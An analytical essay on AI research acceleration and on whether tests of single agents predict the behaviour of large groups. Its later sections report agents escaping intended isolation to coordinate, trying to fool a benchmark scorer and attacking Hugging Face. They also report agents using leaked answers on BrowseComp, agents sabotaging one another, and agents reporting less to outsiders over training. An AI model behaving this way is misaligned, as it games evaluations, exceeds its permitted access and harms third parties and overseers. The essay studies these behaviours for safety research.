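Cutting the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes success on a 300-step job likely instead of very unlikely. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent, however, requires a roughly 22-fold cut in the error rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite METR's finding that the length of task AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. In this simple model, doubling the length means halving the error rate, so a 22-fold cut would take about 13 months. The factor is the same for 30,000 steps as for 300, so the change doesn't become sharper as jobs get longer. It is a gradual crossover, though a company that reviews its plans once a year could experience it as a jump.

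The effect is milder when a program can check whether the job is done, because the company can try again after a failure. It needs about 20 attempts for each success at an error rate of 1 per cent, and about 1.4 at 0.1 per cent. The cost of a finished job falls 15-fold, but the job was already possible at the higher error rate. Agents can also repair their own mistakes. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that errs on 0.1 per cent and repairs none, so better self-checking can matter as much as better accuracy.

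The error rate also depends on the kind of work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reports that OpenAI's models reached an 80 per cent success rate without help on the company's own research tasks only when those tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. He would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from benchmark scores, though he admits that the tasks differ. If the error rate is constant within each kind of work, this 16-fold gap means 16 times as many fatal mistakes per hour. At one doubling every three months, closing the gap would take a year, but OpenAI's results in July were no better than its average for the first seven months of 2026.

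### Losing track of the task

An agent's error rate may also rise steeply when a task gives it too much to track. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested this in three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running software tools in a workable order. Song and Cai varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. At every step, they compared the agent's written description of the situation with the true one.

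In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run with a state size of 5 and in none with a state size of 20 or more. A finer scan, with the fewest conditions per action, put the boundary near 14. In 78 per cent of the failed runs analysed near the boundary, the agent's description of the puzzle had become badly wrong before its first invalid move, typically two steps earlier. The agents were therefore choosing actions that would have made sense in an earlier state of the puzzle.

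Independent mistakes could produce the same drop only if they became much more common. With 100 runs for each combination of settings, the true success rate could be as low as 97 per cent at size 5 and as high as 3 per cent at size 20. If runs were equally long, the error rate per step would have to rise at least a hundredfold while the state grew fourfold. Losing track of the situation is a plausible reason for such a steep rise.

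The title is stronger than the experiment supports. Song and Cai use "phase transition" only to mean a sharp drop between neighbouring points on their grid, where each size is double the last. They did not test whether the drop becomes sharper in a larger system. They also chose the object-moving puzzle for their main tests partly because success had dropped by at least 20 points in a pilot, so the results may exaggerate how common such drops are. However, the other two tasks showed a similar pattern, with boundaries in different places.

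Song and Cai say that stronger models reach the boundary later. They estimate it at 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini got further than GPT-4o despite being a smaller version of it, so the boundary doesn't follow model strength in any simple way. But the boundary does differ between models, which is enough to make gradual progress look sudden to a user. Someone who switched from a model with a boundary of 15.6 to one with a boundary of 18.9 would probably go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a puzzle of size 17.

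### When AI does the research

Feedback could speed up progress itself. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe it with a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, which rises when the same computers can achieve more. L is the amount of research labour, c is a constant, and λ is the parallel-work exponent. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

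While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, L grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement speeds up the next if λ is greater than β, while progress continues but keeps slowing down if λ is smaller.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. This λ gives the 2.6-fold gain from doubling the labour. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, their figure for today's pace. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ, including the two ends of Ord's range for teams of agents,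 and keeps β at 1.01.

| λ | Second doubling takes | Ninth doubling takes | All nine take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 3.4 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1.01 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 5.6 months | 2.1 years | 9 years |
| 0.5 | 6.4 months | 6.3 years | 20 years |

At the end of the first row, software is improving more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Extending that row gives infinitely good software after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

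Crossing the threshold has little immediate effect. If λ were greater than β by only 0.01, the growth rate would take almost 50 years to rise tenfold. As in Henrich's model of culture, conditions just above and just below the threshold look alike for a long time because the difference between them builds up through compounding. What determines L changes more abruptly. A forecaster who fitted a trend while companies were hiring people could be wrong once the workforce grew with the software.

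### Which values to use

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β is above 1, which, with their λ of 1, means a β below 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of their three research areas the 90 per cent range extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Computing power was growing fast in the years they studied, so they may have credited researchers with progress that came from the added computing power.

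Ramez Naam objects that experiments with teams of agents show far lower returns. If output rises only with the logarithm of the number of agents, the loop must eventually slow for any β above zero, because every positive power of A outgrows its logarithm. If output instead follows a power law, the objection is weaker than the lower rows of the table suggest. When labour and software both grow at steady rates, the formula gives a ratio of software growth to labour growth of λ/β. So if the λ of human researchers was 0.6, β must have been about 0.43 to fit the same history. Progress would still speed up, but a tenfold rise in its pace would take three years instead of 17 months. A low λ for agents therefore stops the acceleration only if it is well below the λ of the human researchers behind past progress. Ord thinks the two values are about the same.

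Even a feedback loop that fades could begin with a burst. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. If research labour rose a thousandfold overnight, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.01, progress would start at about 32 times today's pace and slow to today's pace after about a year. By then, software would have improved nearly 900-fold, which would take almost four years at today's pace. With λ = 0.1, the same burst would improve software only slightly more than twofold. These figures assume that automation arrives all at once and that experiments never wait for computers, so they are closer to upper limits than forecasts.

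Some software improvements let the same computers run more copies of a model, while others let the model do tasks it couldn't do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the first kind as an increase in the number of AI researchers, and the second as only raising a limit set by the tasks that people must still do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, research capacity can't exceed L/(1 − α), where L is now the human workforce. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, unlimited computing power would raise capacity only tenfold, as in Amdahl's law.

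### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each gain in AI capability would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They multiply the strengths of three links: from research effort to better algorithms, from better algorithms to more capable models, and from more capable models back to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs.

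They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown equally fast, each tripling every year, which gives the first link a strength of 1. For the second link, they estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third link must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

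Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

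Naam estimates the gap at five to ten times. The survey implies a gap of about 3.5 to 7 times, which overlaps with his estimate, whereas Anthropic's fourfold figure implies less than two. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI helps researchers today, which self-reports measure poorly.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the value of each point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that this value has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

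Such an acceleration could be brief or narrow. Suppose training has two stages that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that stage becomes, total efficiency can't more than double, because the other stage still needs the same resources as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI could advance quickly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results, and more slowly in work that is harder to judge.

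### Computing power, experiments and time

More researchers may not help if they all need the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Computing would limit progress much less if researchers could learn enough from small experiments. Kaplan and Hoffmann's scaling laws show that some extrapolation from small models works, but nobody knows how well it works for every kind of improvement.

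Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress in algorithms came from methods like these. With computing power fixed, AI researchers might discover methods that they can't yet use. But companies could have found such methods because they expected bigger computers, in which case researchers who don't expect them might look for other improvements.

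The time each feedback loop takes is a separate limit on growth. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this time rapidly approaches zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential if it doesn't. Large training runs can take three months or more, whereas the ninth doubling in Chan's example takes two weeks. To keep up that pace, developers would have to get several doublings from each run or keep improving a model after its main training.

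Data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate mathematics problems and keep the examples whose answers are correct, which gives later models reliable training data. But Chan and colleagues think fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

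In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, but a METR study of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November 2026, found one. Since October 2025, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) on its version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate includes unreleased models.

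METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's reservations that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers work that is easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence.

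Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as AI in mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium problem. But Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Progress could still speed up despite rising costs, though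 the speed may come from developers spending more.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* relays a similar objection from sceptics, who say that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because a developer can also spend more on experiments and on running research agents. OpenAI, for example, said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating even if all these inputs were held fixed. Anthropic's inputs were growing, so a doubled pace could have come from either a strong loop or a weaker one with more spending.

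## Whether tests of small models and single agents predict larger systems

A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers test small models first and extrapolate. People who check models for dangerous abilities or behaviour often do something similar with agents, testing them one at a time and assuming that a thousand copies will act the same way. Neither method is safe to rely on if behaviour can change with scale. Forecasts for single models have a long record, and some were very accurate. The evidence for groups is newer and less encouraging.

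### Forecasting loss and test scores

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, where C is training compute and c is the floor below which loss can't fall. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss on a body of OpenAI's own code very closely, although each smaller model had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

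OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on the HumanEval programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the transformation that straightened the addition scores, taking the negative logarithm of the success rate. Averaged over a set of problems, this quantity falls roughly as a power of compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecasts were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest level.

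The method uses the logarithm of the small models' success rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only on problems that they solve at least once in many tries. It can't forecast whether larger models will gain an ability that the small ones lack entirely. Extrapolation can also get the direction of change wrong. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads the odds and the outcome of a bet and has to judge whether taking it was wise. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

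Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast than loss because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the right one, as Rylan Schaeffer and others explained in 2024. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30 per cent. Its answer is marked correct if the other three options have 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but not if one of them has 40.

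Average scores across many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. David Owen of Epoch AI found in 2024 that forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute missed the average score on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks by about 6 percentage points, but missed scores on individual tasks by about 18. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that task scores followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. A developer can therefore forecast a model's average performance fairly well and still be wrong about a specific ability that matters for safety.

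### Forecasting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that small models don't yet show. Their method relies on the finding that extra training on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples increase this shift. They fitted a curve to the shift and extrapolated to almost no examples to estimate how strong a model must be to show the ability without the extra training.

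They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and the GSM8K school mathematics problems. In some cases it correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The HumanEval forecast covered a thousandfold increase, but there the small models already had some success. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year, so even a successful fourfold forecast gives at most about a year's warning.

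All these forecasts assume that the developer builds the large model the same way as the small ones. Extrapolating from GPT-4's predecessors could not have predicted the change in the trend in 2024, when developers began training models to reason. Even good benchmark forecasts may be a poor guide to performance on real work, as Naam found when he compared OpenAI models' benchmark scores with their results on the company's own research tasks.

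### From one agent to a group

Tests of separate agents predict a group's results best when the agents don't depend on one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum while searching 15 open-source software projects for security faults. They found 266 faults, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter of the tokens. About half of the faults the group found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, they found faults at a similar rate per token, but only 12 faults were on both lists. The separate agents' results therefore predicted the group's efficiency fairly well but were a poor guide to what it would find.

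Tests of single agents are poor predictors of how groups perform when the agents must combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it was based on. Groups based on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups based on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

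In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write a fantasy game together, and Anthropic measured the share of their proposed changes that ended up in the finished program. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, that share fell steeply as groups grew. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. A test with ten agents would have underestimated the problem. However, the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten agents to 3,160 with 80, so conflicts could multiply this much without any threshold.

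Newer models completed most of their changes even in large groups, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most changes. A curve measured on one generation of models therefore predicted the next generation's results poorly, much as Kim and colleagues' formula failed to predict the best arrangement for newer models.

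Testing one agent can predict some failures of large groups, if the tester also knows the limits of the system the agents will share. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had to share a queue for computing jobs wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. If a system can handle 300 requests a second and each agent makes 30, it will fail somewhere above ten agents. This is a real threshold in group size, but it comes from the queue's capacity and doesn't require any change in how the agents behave.

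Other behaviour can't occur in a test of one agent but appears in very small groups. When three agents received contradictory instructions for rewriting the same program, all the models tested began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An inexpensive test with three agents would have revealed this difference.

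### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It meant to keep them isolated and believed it was testing single agents. OpenAI says it normally isolates agents this way and lets them delegate and communicate in only a fraction of its training and evaluation. The agents found a way to leave one another messages, and many went on to attack the company Hugging Face.

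METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves. One agent set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. About 700 joined the attack.

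Many of the agents had tasks that, through a flaw in the benchmark, were impossible, and they wanted a general way to fool the automatic scorer. At first they mostly asked one another questions. A division of work then developed:

- One agent became the main *coordinator* and sent hundreds of assignments. It was responsible for about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.
- Agents that received assignments often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator.
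- *Recruiters* looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and persuaded them to try experiments likely to ruin their own tasks.
- Agents marked shared resources with words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to avoid disrupting one another, though coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

The recruiters' work shows most clearly how the group differed in kind from a single agent. A lone agent gains nothing from an experiment that ends its own run, but other agents on the board could use the result. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. During the period studied, however, the group never found the general method it wanted, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

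The three investigators behind METR's account of the organisation had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They warn that these AI analyses may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

### What the incident says about size

The incident doesn't show that 1,200 agents, or any other number, was a threshold. Nobody repeated the evaluation with 10 agents or 100. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the group was largest when the evaluation had been running longest and there were the most stored messages to read. The extra time or messages could have caused the same behaviour.

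Training was another factor. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared board in May, when one asked whether any other had a missing file it needed. The internal research model behind most of the July activity was trained while such a board existed. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The same behaviour might therefore have appeared with only a few dozen copies of this model, and might not have appeared with even a thousand copies of a model without that history.

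The agents clearly influenced one another. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the others with their work. OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four causes of the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. But copies of one model facing the same obstacle would tend to make the same choice even without influence, so the 90 per cent figure can't be used to measure how strong the influence was.

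The number of agents can matter a great deal even without a threshold. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A tester who runs 300 separate agents has a 3 per cent chance of seeing this happen, while one who runs 20,000 agents has an 86 per cent chance. The expected number of such agents rises in proportion to the total, with no abrupt change, but the consequences are not proportional because every agent that finds a board can use it. Even if none of 300 tested agents shows a behaviour, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean about ten such agents in a group of a thousand.

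### Shortcuts and silence

In March 2026 Anthropic used an improved check to look for questions on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in an unintended way, such as by finding a leaked solution. The check flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions (0.87 per cent) when several agents worked together and 3 (0.24 per cent) when one worked alone.

This suggests that agents take more shortcuts in a group than they would alone, but the evidence is weak. If the true rates were equal, 14 cases would split at least this unevenly about 6 per cent of the time. The three single-agent cases also include only those that an earlier check had missed. The gap almost disappears for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the improved check flagged 11 cases with several agents and 9 with one, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

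The two setups also differed in more than the number of agents. The lone Opus agent could use up to ten million tokens. In the group, a coordinator with a limit of one million sent out helpers that each had their own working memory. A group that opens more web pages will come across more leaked answers even if every agent is as honest as before. Comparing the number of shortcuts per page read would help separate the two explanations. The group also didn't always need the shortcut. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 Opus questions again, the agents still answered 8 correctly.

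Tests of Avalon-M1, the model trained to run as a small company, show how a safety test can miss a change by measuring only one kind of behaviour. Zarov and colleagues put its agents in three scenarios during training: an attempt to take control from humans, a cyberattack and a doctored safety report. No agent joined the takeover or the attack, and at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign the report at every stage.

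During training, agents became less likely to tell people outside the company what was happening. This decline persisted in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, but in the safety-report scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because it was not rewarded, though they did not test this. Measuring only refusals would have shown no effect of training. Because the change came with more training rather than more agents, it is not evidence of a size threshold. It does suggest that developers who train agents to work as a team should repeat their safety tests afterwards.

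### How to test for a group threshold

An experiment to find a threshold would have to separate the factors that increased together at OpenAI. The table lists what the experiment would vary.

| What to vary | What to keep the same | What this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Model, task, time and budget per agent | Whether size matters by itself |
| Whether agents can communicate | Number of agents | Whether they influence one another or share a tendency |
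| Messages already on the board | Number of agents | Whether stored messages can replace numbers |
| Experience of other agents in training | Number of agents and rules of contact | Whether the behaviour was learned beforehand |
| How strongly agents respond to one another | One group size at a time, then repeat at others | Whether the change sharpens as groups grow |

A first test of the third row needs only one agent. A researcher could show it a recorded board from a group of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents and see whether it joins in. If its choices depend on the messages and not on how many agents wrote them, a small group with a long history could be as risky as a large one. Researchers could then use the recorded choices to simulate larger groups, as Flint and colleagues did for their word game. In that game, a lone agent's preference often failed to predict the group's.

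The main experiment would be expensive. Twenty runs at each of five sizes (4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 agents) would take 27,280 agents, three quarters of them in the largest groups. That is within the range of what OpenAI launched in July, but few others could afford it. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out rare disasters, since an event that never happens in any of them could still have a true rate of 14 per cent. It would be better to measure things that happen in every run, such as how many agents accept work from others or how quickly they join a shared project.

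They should also record a forecast for the largest groups before running them, as OpenAI did internally for GPT-4 before its training ended. A miss would be evidence of a threshold only if it was larger than the variation between runs and recurred when they repeated the experiment. Researchers might also be able to adapt Snell's method by training agents to cooperate more readily, finding the smallest group in which a behaviour appears, and extrapolating back to ordinary agents. They would have to test whether extra training moves a group threshold as smoothly as it moved the thresholds of single models.
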